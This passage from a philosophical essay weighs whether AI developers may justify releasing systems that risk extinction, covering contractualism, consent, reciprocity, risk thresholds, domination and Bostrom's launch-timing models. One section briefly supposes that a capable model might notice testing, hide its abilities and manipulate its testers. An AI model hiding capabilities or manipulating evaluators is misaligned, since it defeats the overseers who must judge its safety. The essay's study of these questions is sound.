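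Frick might accept the result, since he describes his view as "counting the numbers without aggregating". All 26 hostages would also ask you to let the villain shoot at the ordinary box, and it seems odd to overrule them for their own sake. But before anyone looks inside the boxes, each hostage also has a reason to want you not to look. If you did, you would have to save whoever was in the ordinary box, and everyone's average would fall from 9.62 to 9.52.

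This problem doesn't arise when a danger threatens everyone alike. Testing an AI system that could kill everyone won't single out victims, but it may reveal whether the system is dangerous, which everyone has a reason to want to know before its release. The hostages could argue that ignorance improves people's prospects, but a developer can't use that argument to defend skipping an affordable test.

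*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes an alternative called "objective ex ante contractualism", which discounts a complaint for real chance in the outcome but not for people's ignorance of it. A child would then have a small complaint if Vaccine 2's protecting her were really a matter of chance, but a complaint against certain death if her genes already doomed her, even if nobody knew she was one of the thousand. Frick and Rüger think this distinction makes no moral difference, whereas Spiekermann holds that doomed children are owed a better reason than good odds they never really had.

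If training has already settled whether a system will attack people, then on the objective version, the developer's estimate of 10% no longer reduces anyone's complaint to a tenth of its size. This is because everyone has a complaint against certain death if the system is dangerous, and nobody has a complaint about dying if it is safe. But the developer still has to decide what to do without knowing which kind of system it has, and an ex ante contractualist like Frick would say that this is why we need to use the probabilities we have.

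### Killing people chosen by lot

Good odds for everyone can also come from schemes that most people find monstrous. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagines a society where, when patients are dying for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill her to save several others with her organs. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of a million die each year for lack of an organ, and that one body can save five patients. Without the lottery, each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000. With it, doctors kill 200 people to save the 1,000, and the risk falls to 1 in 5,000.

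Forced medical experiments could have the same effect. Suppose a disease will kill 10,000 of the million people, and researchers can find a cure in time only through experiments that kill 100 people chosen by lot. Each person's risk falls from 1% to 0.01%. If nobody knows in advance who will fall ill, both schemes give everyone better prospects, and both use a fair draw. Judged by the ex ante Pareto principle alone, both are improvements.

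Frick tries to avoid this result with what he calls a "decomposition test", which breaks a procedure down into the separate actions people perform in carrying it out. Each action must be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it, even if the procedure as a whole looked good to everyone at the start.

Drawing lots for the experiments harms nobody. But after the draw, the researchers know whom they are about to kill, and they have to justify the experiments to her. She is certain to die if they go ahead, while nobody else faces more than a 1% risk if they stop. Her complaint is by far the strongest, so the experiments fail the test. Vaccine 2 passes because each child's risk is still 1 in 1,000 when the doctors give the injections, and the doctors do nothing afterwards that they would need to justify to the children who will die.

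A draw for a kidney also passes the test. After the coin toss, the doctor knows that the loser will die if she gives the kidney to the winner. But if she gives it to the loser, the winner will die, and his complaint would be just as strong. The test therefore fits the idea that it is just to hold a lottery when somebody has to lose.

The survival lottery is harder to condemn with this test. When the doctors come for the person whose number was drawn, they also know which five patients need her organs. Each of those patients will die without them, so each stands to lose as much as she does. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break the tie, which would favour killing her. To reject the lottery, a contractualist has to add that a healthy person's claim not to be killed is stronger than a patient's claim to be saved. Most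 people would agree, but that reason for rejecting the lottery doesn't depend on anyone's odds.

The test also depends on how people divide a procedure into actions. The operator in case B presses a single switch, and his machine then picks one of the ten islanders and kills him. Suppose the machine also makes a medicine that improves each islander's overall chances of survival. The operator passes the test because each islander faces a 10% risk when he presses the switch, and he never has to act against someone he knows will die. Engineers could similarly reduce the forced experiments to one button press by building a machine that seized people at random and experimented on them. It is hard to believe that automating the experiments would make them acceptable.

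James treats forced experiments differently. He argues that the issue is how much each person's interest in controlling what happens to her own body weighs against the possibility of saving lives, rather than how probable the harm is. If that interest is strong enough to defeat the case for the experiments, it also rules out the automated version, however good the odds. He also imagines an execution lottery with two stages. The first decides whether there will be an execution and is heavily weighted against it, and the second decides whom to execute. By chance, the lottery has never reached the second stage. Frick's test explains why it is still wrong to run this lottery, since the officials could not justify its last step to the person they would have to kill.

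### What an AI release would have to offer

A company that releases an AI system doesn't draw a victim's name and then seek that person out. Each person's risk is the same when the company acts as when it made its decision, so a single release can pass the decomposition test. The company also doesn't plan to use anyone's body or death to benefit others, so the most obvious objection to the survival lottery doesn't apply.

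Ex post contractualists have less to object to when a risk is all-or-nothing, as in case C, than in the vaccine case. With Vaccine 2, somebody will almost certainly die, although each child's own risk is only 0.1%. With an all-or-nothing risk, the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's own risk. An ex post contractualist who follows Rüger in considering how likely a loss is would therefore discount the complaint about as much as Frick does.

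Ex ante and ex post contractualists would disagree about a random cull that was certain to kill 10% of people. Each person's risk would be the same as in a gamble with a 10% chance of killing everyone, so Frick's argument would treat the cull and the gamble alike, at least if a single action both chose the cull's victims and killed them. An ex post contractualist would count the victims' complaints in full, because the cull would be certain to have victims. This is a further reason to distinguish the gamble from the cull, but a developer who relies on the ex ante Pareto principle can't use it.

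A company trains a system, evaluates it, releases it, updates it and decides each day to leave it running, so passing the test once is not enough. Suppose evaluations before release raise the estimated risk from 1% to 30%. The company can't justify the release by saying that the project was a good bet for everyone when training began, just as the researchers can't justify an experiment to its victim by reminding her that the draw improved her prospects.

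Small risks also add up over a series of releases. James notes that the chance of killing someone on a drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but a regulator who can see thousands of such trips may have to consider it. If twenty releases each carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. People would face that total risk even if each company could truthfully say that its own release added little.

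Even for one release, "better prospects" has to mean better than the other options. A company should compare releasing its system now with delaying the release to make the system safer, not only with a world that never gets the technology. Suppose that a successful release would add ten years to everyone's life, that a release today has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, and that two more years of work would reduce that chance to 5%. These figures are invented to show how the comparison works, and Bostrom's models assume much larger gains. The table gives the average number of years each person can expect to live.

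| Years left without the system | Never release | Release now | Release in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Adult: 40 | 40 | 45 | 47.6 |
| Child: 80 | 80 | 81 | 85.6 |

Releasing the system now is better for all three people than never releasing it, so the ex ante Pareto principle would recommend the release if those were the only options. But the company could also delay, and the adult would gain 2.6 years from waiting and the child 4.6. The company therefore can't tell either of them that it did what was best for them. The release looks justifiable to everyone only if the comparison leaves out the delay.

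Delay isn't best for everyone either, because the patient will die before the two years are over. The principle doesn't settle cases where people's interests conflict, so an ex ante contractualist has to compare their complaints. The patient would lose 8.9 years if the company waited, more than the child would lose if it didn't. If complaints depend only on expected years of life, the patient's is the strongest, and the company should release the system now.

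It would be surprising if one dying patient could justify doubling the risk to everyone else. One could reply that the child's claim is stronger because he is asking the company not to endanger him, whereas the patient is asking it for a benefit. A contractualist who accepts this has given up the idea that only good odds count. The company should also look for ways to help the patient without endangering everyone, such as a narrower system that can only search for treatments. James similarly argues that even if everyone can expect to benefit from an industry, its workers can still reasonably demand affordable safety measures.

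The patient resembles Jones in the mine, whose claim to rescue outweighed the other workers' smaller claims, however many workers there were. When a risk threatens everyone, ex ante complaints also fail to reflect the number of people who could die. A test pilot who flies alone with a 1% chance of dying has the same complaint as each of eight billion people who face a 1% chance of all dying together. If twenty expected deaths in a mine could make Frick consider the total loss of life as well as the strongest complaint, a 1% chance of extinction should too, since it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the people who would never be born.

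## Can consent, an exchange of risks or a low probability justify the gamble?

Suppose you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, expects any sane passenger to say no. But the driver did at least ask, and if his passengers had all been thrill-seekers who said yes, it would be hard to argue that he wronged them.

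Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences each give Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

The difference in stakes is less one-sided than Häggström suggests, because the possible benefits are greater too. He replies that the harm would still be many orders of magnitude larger than the intended benefit, but people who expect AI to cure most diseases would dispute this. His point about permission doesn't depend on how large the benefits are.

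### Asking eight billion people

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before they operate, so she has to understand the risks and be free to refuse. If an AI release needed the same consent from everyone it endangered, one refusal would stop it. The same rule would stop much else, though it may seem right for a risk of extinction. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke slightly raises my risk of illness.

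A veto limited to risks that might kill everyone would not block cars or coal. But people would have to agree on how probable a catastrophe must be before anyone could veto an action that risks it, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a global disaster. Häggström mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. A veto would also let one person decide for every patient who might die without a drug that the AI system could discover.

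Häggström concludes that the kind of consent used in medicine doesn't suit projects on this scale. He thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect almost everyone. He still thinks companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. Even a successful project would disrupt the labour market and transform society, so going ahead without such consent seems to him an injustice to everybody.

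Recent surveys suggest that American voters are worried but have not had an election of this kind. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, since someone can fear extinction and still put the cost of food first. But candidates have little reason to build their campaigns around a subject that so few voters put near the top.

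In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, two-thirds of American adults thought it likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Likely" meant a chance of 61% or more. These answers are predictions about careless development, so we can't infer from them what risk people would accept from careful development.

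AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that pollsters have rarely asked the public to weigh the trade-offs of different approaches to AI oversight. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels about these trade-offs on 10 and 11 June 2026, and weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, education and 2024 presidential vote. Asking people about trade-offs is closer to asking for their consent than asking about their fears is. But choosing between kinds of regulation differs from accepting a stated chance of death, and a sample that resembles the electorate has no authority to accept a risk on its behalf.

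An election would have that authority over only part of the problem, because Americans could vote to accept a risk that falls mostly on people in other countries, and children have no vote anywhere. Häggström wants regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements shortly afterwards. Even then, some people would face a risk they had voted against. Democracies often impose such risks on minorities, for example when they build nuclear power stations, so a vote can make a decision legitimate without each person's consent.

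A developer can't justify endangering its customers by saying that they consented when they used its products, because a customer who cancels her subscription is in as much danger as before. The argument is even weaker for her neighbours, who never signed up.

Another option is to appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. In the example from the last section, releasing a system immediately would raise an adult's average remaining life from 40 years to 45, despite a 10% chance that everyone dies at once. Someone who judges by averages would agree to the release, but someone who wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible would refuse. Hansson argues that contract theorists have found no single rule for risky choices that everyone would adopt. A developer therefore can't justify the release by assuming that people would use the rule that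 permits it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a better reply in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. Critics ask who gave AI companies the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars, which caused enormous upheavals without anyone voting on them first. This is a good answer to the claim that transforming society without asking is always unjust. It is much weaker when the risk is extinction, which can't be reversed, whereas a city that regrets the car can still close its streets to traffic.

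A developer acting alone can't meet Häggström's condition, but it can refrain from lobbying against a public decision, wait for one to be made, and obey the result.

### Do we get anything in return?

Drivers never asked for our consent either, but most of us accept the danger they put us in. Hansson thinks this is because we benefit from an arrangement that allows everyone to drive. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and looks for a rule for when that right is overridden. He considers five rules, each correcting a fault in the one before.

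| A person may be exposed to a risk only if | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|
| A greater benefit to somebody outweighs it | A factory could enrich a country while its neighbours bear all the danger from its pollution |
| A greater benefit to her outweighs it | She gains nothing from strangers driving in Stockholm, so she could stop them all |
| It benefits her, or several people face the same risk under a system that benefits her overall | People could trade risks of the same kind, but not of different kinds |
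| It is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Workers in dangerous jobs might gain very little while a protected class gains a great deal |
| That system is also equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the advantages | Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary |

The fourth rule lets people trade one kind of danger for another. Suppose you live near a factory that makes something a stranger uses but you never do, and he lives near a factory that makes something you use. You each bear a small risk for the other's benefit. The fifth rule adds that such trades must be fair. Under ordinary risk analysis, a company has to show that the total benefits exceed the total risks, but Hansson's rule requires it to justify exposing each person.

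In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher had already used a similar idea to explain when people should pay for injuries they cause. Under his "paradigm of reciprocity", liability depends on how much risk the two parties impose on each other and whether the one who caused the injury has an excuse. He contrasts this with a "paradigm of reasonableness", under which liability depends on a utilitarian calculation. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher described the paradigm of reciprocity as Kantian.

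Two careful drivers on the same road impose roughly equal risks on each other, so on Fletcher's view each returns the risk the other imposes. But if a man stores dynamite in his cellar and his neighbours store nothing more dangerous than paint, he puts them in far more danger than they put him in. He should therefore pay if it explodes, even if he stored it carefully.

AI development is more like the dynamite example. A few companies endanger everyone, and a farmer in Peru cannot impose a similar risk on their executives. The companies do endanger one another's staff, but that exchange leaves out almost everybody else, just as two men shooting at each other across a busy street leave out the people walking past.

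A developer could object that reciprocity is the wrong test. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity for its own sake and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town endangers pedestrians more than they endanger her. Few of them would call this unfair, because any of them might need an ambulance.

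The developer's best argument is therefore that AI resembles the ambulance. The farmer can't impose a similar risk on the developer in return, but she might get better medicines, cheaper goods and a longer life. This fits Hansson's rule, which allows people to exchange a risk for a different kind of benefit.

Slavny's considerations still make the argument hard to defend. The company can avoid the risk by leaving its system switched off, but the farmer can do nothing to avoid it. She is also less certain to receive the system's benefits than a pedestrian in a town with a public hospital is to get an ambulance. If investors become immensely rich and the farmer gets only a free chatbot, the arrangement resembles the divided society that led Hansson to add his fifth rule.

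A company could do something about this by binding itself to sell important medicines cheaply or give away part of its profits. But Hansson asks for an equitable social system, and a single company can't supply one, because that also depends on taxes, health services and what other companies do. The system also has to work to the farmer's advantage, and a fair share of a bad bet would not, so the company would need to show that her prospects are good, as ex ante contractualists require. If humanity went extinct, the company could not pay her the compensation that Fletcher's view would require.

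### When is a risk small enough?

A developer would need neither consent nor an exchange of risks if the risk were small enough. Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10^30 chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. It is hard to say how far above that figure a risk becomes too large to ignore.

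The difficulty is especially serious for people who believe in a right against being put at risk. Hansson takes an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that the tradition of such rights treats stealing even a penny or a pin as a violation. A theory that sets no lower limit on the size of a harm has no obvious way to set one on its probability. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways out: setting a threshold anyway, or permitting the risks and compensating people for them. It finds serious practical problems with both, and regards the difficulty as apparently fatal to the right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

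Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tries to defend this right by rethinking what a risk is. We can judge a risk by how probable the harm is, or by how abnormal events would have to be for it to happen. A careful driver kills someone only if something goes wrong, such as a brake failing. If I load one of a gun's thousand chambers at random and fire at you, nothing has to go wrong for you to die, even though your death is unlikely. By the second standard, if AI developers' ordinary training methods could produce a system with deadly goals, a catastrophe would be one of the normal results of what they do, and their position would differ from the careful driver's.

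In practice, regulators use numerical thresholds. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people have accepted these levels, but that this doesn't prove they are acceptable.

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the greatest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%, which is 200 times the highest limit in Hansson's range.

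Aaronson distinguished the figure from a forecast in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, because the two are easy to confuse. He also put the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and gave a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. Before AI, he already thought that dangers such as nuclear war and climate change made the chance of an existential catastrophe this century much higher than 2%. He favours continuing AI research with "extreme caution".

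His second post contains a better defence of a 2% risk than curiosity. If the other dangers to humanity add up to 10% and AI would halve them, humanity would be safer overall even with a 2% risk from AI. The halving is an invented figure, but if something like it were true, refusing to build AI would also be a gamble. However, this defence would rest on the good AI might do, and a developer would have to show that no safer way of building it would achieve the same thing.

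It is also unclear why Aaronson's figure should bind anyone else. He would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true, but a woman with a newborn baby might not accept even a one-in-a-million risk to her child to find out. If the most cautious person's figure applied to everyone, one person could again veto the gamble. If the average figure applied, the woman would face a risk she had refused, and the developer would again need democratic authority to impose it.

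### Two per cent each time

Accepting a 2% risk once would not justify accepting it for each new model, because small risks add up, as they did over the twenty releases in the last section. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and new versions of Claude, Gemini and other systems. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases, since the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^35, or about 0.49.

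This calculation assumes that the releases are independent, meaning that surviving one gives no evidence about the danger of the next, but that assumption may be false. Suppose all 35 systems come from the same training method, which has a 2% chance of making every system deadly and otherwise makes them all safe. If we survived the first release, the other 34 would add no risk, so the total risk would stay at 2%.

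But a rule that permits a 2% risk each time can still allow a large total risk, even if the systems' risks are dependent. Suppose a company re-estimates the risk before every release, taking account of how earlier releases went. A good record lowers its estimate, so it builds something more capable, until the estimate is back at 2%. If its estimates are right and it takes the full 2% risk each time, the chance of surviving 35 releases is again about 49%, however much the systems have in common.

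To keep the total at 2% over 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. No company can enforce such a limit alone, because its competitors' releases count towards the same total. Aaronson's definition doesn't require the mistake, since he was describing one bargain, in which humanity takes the risk and gets its answers. A developer could reply that most releases are minor updates that add almost no risk, and that a few large advances carry most of the danger. That may be true, but the developer would then have to identify those advances beforehand and count their risks towards a total.

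A run of safe releases is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If each of 35 independent releases carried a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them would be about even. Häggström accepts that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster, but attributes this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough.

### Proving that the risk is small

Häggström doesn't specify his own Faust parameter, but says it is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 per cent. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people troubles him, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously but won't rely on it alone, since philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

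Hansson gives a related reason for caution about averages. If seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, they will actually save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. An all-or-nothing risk with 8,000 expected deaths will never cause anything like 8,000 deaths. The average is still useful for comparing risks, but we can't defend acting on it by saying that things will even out in the long run.

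How sure a developer must be also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully and saying that he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could still reasonably refuse. He also argues that the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of a risk. Suppose a company estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly mistaken and the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

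Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, when the people in charge did not yet know that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that the risks needed further research.

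He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that their current tests can't show this. Testers can try only some of the situations a model will encounter in use. A capable model might also notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. And testers have to work with the model before anyone knows whether it is safe, so a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers first.

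Low probability is the only one of the three justifications that a developer can sometimes establish alone. A developer can be confident that a chess program won't kill everyone, because the program has no way to do so, and the public doesn't need to vote on it. Low probability becomes much harder to establish as systems gain the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, because the developer then has to rely on how the system will behave.

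### The power to decide

Even if a developer reduced the risk to a very low level, people might still object that their lives depended on the decisions of a company they could not control. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that putting someone at risk can wrong them in this way even if no harm follows. One of their examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tires of self-driving cars being tested on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted "to be part of their beta test".

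Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to another person's unchecked power. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Such power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over how its holder uses it. A risk is a case of domination when it comes from someone with arbitrary power over people's safety and those people can't easily escape.

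On this account, a developer's good character doesn't fully answer the complaint. Amodei may well mean it when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. But if the company alone decides when that condition has been met, everyone else depends on its judgment and goodwill, as the enslaved man depends on his master's. Their dependence is also unusually hard to escape, whereas a family in Chandler could at least move to another town.

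An obvious objection is that the account implies that too many activities are wrong. People who throw a frisbee in a park put strangers at a slight risk without asking them, and nobody thinks of them as masters. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against such activities, but that their benefits often outweigh it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that domination is likely to make imposing a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. If the benefits of playing frisbee can outweigh domination, a developer can argue that the benefits of a cure for cancer do too. The developer would then need to show that it couldn't offer the cure while giving up some of its power.

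A developer could also deny that its power is arbitrary, since it has to obey the law and can lose its customers. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone outside the company can stop a release. Companies testing self-driving cars obeyed the law in Arizona, but Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that they had moved there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule the condition that a system of risk-taking must not involve domination. They suggest giving the people at risk a part in the decision and the means to contest it. Of the demands in this section, this may be the easiest for a developer to begin meeting while acting alone. The developer could irrevocably give an independent body, with members chosen by the public, the power to block a release.

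Sharing the decision would not make the system itself safer, and the body might approve a risk of 10%. It also would not answer every complaint, since Maheshwari and Nyholm's account concerns relations between adults, and endangering a baby must be wrong at least partly for other reasons. But a body with power over several companies could add up the risks of all their releases and refuse the next one when the total is too high, which none of the companies can do alone.

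## Is the risk optional if everyone now alive will die anyway?

The ten islanders in case C would all have survived if the operator had left his machine off, but they would have died eventually. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues for accepting risks from AI on the grounds that people die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

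Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a slowly growing risk of a fatal attack. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one other writers have made with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

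If this comparison is right, a developer resembles the doctors in Frick's virus example more than the operator in case C, because people are already dying and the developer offers an uncertain cure. But the release would not be a fair lottery, because everyone is mortal and so there is no burden to assign by lot. Bostrom argues that the gamble could be good for people now alive, without appealing to fairness between people.

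### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people would have 40 years left on average without it. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age worldwide, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding.

Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He considers this estimate conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people now.

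Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. People can then expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years if the launch goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't, so the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even a 90% risk of extinction would leave people an average of 140 years to live. The argument would permit large risks even if success didn't let people live for many centuries. If success added only 20 years, the launch would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

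However, the threshold depends on how much people would gain, not on the certainty that they will die. If success added one year to everyone's life, the same calculation would allow a risk of only 2.4%, although everyone would be just as sure to die eventually. The operator can't excuse himself by saying that the islanders were mortal, since a murderer could say the same of his victim. The burden that the launch might impose is death this year in a disaster that a company caused, which we can avoid even though we must all die at some time.

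Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a "person-affecting" perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and trying to change that would have other effects.

The version of the paper on his website calls it "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but the version he posted on a forum calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is more accurate, because the figure of 1,400 years depends on treatments that nobody has invented and on everyone receiving them.

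### Waiting for a better surgeon

A heart patient would ask whether the operation might be safer next year. Bostrom's later models include this option of waiting. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, and that safety research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk and research cuts the risk by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people will die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

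The general formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. Research reduces the risk at rate *r*, which is about 0.105 when the risk falls by a tenth each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately.

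Some launches that would be acceptable under the simple model become unacceptable once waiting is an option. With a 50% risk, launching today gives people an average of 700 years, far more than 40. On the same assumptions, waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. If a company launched today because the risk was well below 97%, each person would therefore lose about 210 years on average.

At the best moment to launch, after those 9.4 years, the risk of extinction would still be about 19%. By then, another year of ageing and disease would take away more expected years of life than another year of research would save. If research halved the risk every year, the best moment would come when the risk had fallen to about 3%.

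Bostrom then discounts future years of life by 3% a year, to reflect that many people care less about benefits in the distant future. At that rate, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years are worth about 33. The threshold in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

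He also considers life after a successful launch being twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. Finally, he allows for people valuing each extra year less the more years they already have. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining life or kill us immediately. The table gives the best delay if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, apart from the one it changes.

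| Assumption | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years by 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Much longer delays can be optimal when the risk is high and research is very slow. With the 3% discount rate, a 50% risk and no progress in safety, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

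Bostrom's more detailed models allow for faster research once researchers have a system they can test directly. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk today would be 50%. The best pause once the system exists is then 1.3 years. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would be less than four months. If developers could also speed up their work, the best launch date in the model would be 3.7 years earlier.

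Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom imagines researchers who don't know how dangerous a system is but can run tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to about three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results make it reasonable to launch sooner. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

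Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could do harm. For example, a pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, they may never launch. This is a reason to set conditions for ending a pause, but it doesn't make launching today unavoidable, since Bostrom's own models treat the launch date as a choice.

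How long we would live without superintelligence isn't fixed either. Bostrom imagines learning that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then be best to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of us could expect to survive that long. In the forum discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But he noted that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that few people have signed up for cryonics. We should still ask whether medicine could extend our lives before we accept the risk of launching superintelligence.

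### One operation for eight billion patients

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that others can still work out the trade-offs to help him. He thinks we can likewise study how a choice about AI affects people's interests without settling who ought to make it.

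This is a good defence of doing the calculation. It also means the calculation can't show that a company is permitted to launch. A surgeon needs her patient's consent however good her survival statistics are, and some of the eight billion people at risk from a launch would refuse.

Their interests also conflict, like those of the dying patient and the child in the earlier example. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, then under the simple model the patient, with one year left, should accept a risk of up to 95%, but the child, with 80 years left, should accept no more than 20%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. On such a view, the best date would be earlier than his other models suggest,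 because the worse off have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a safer one.

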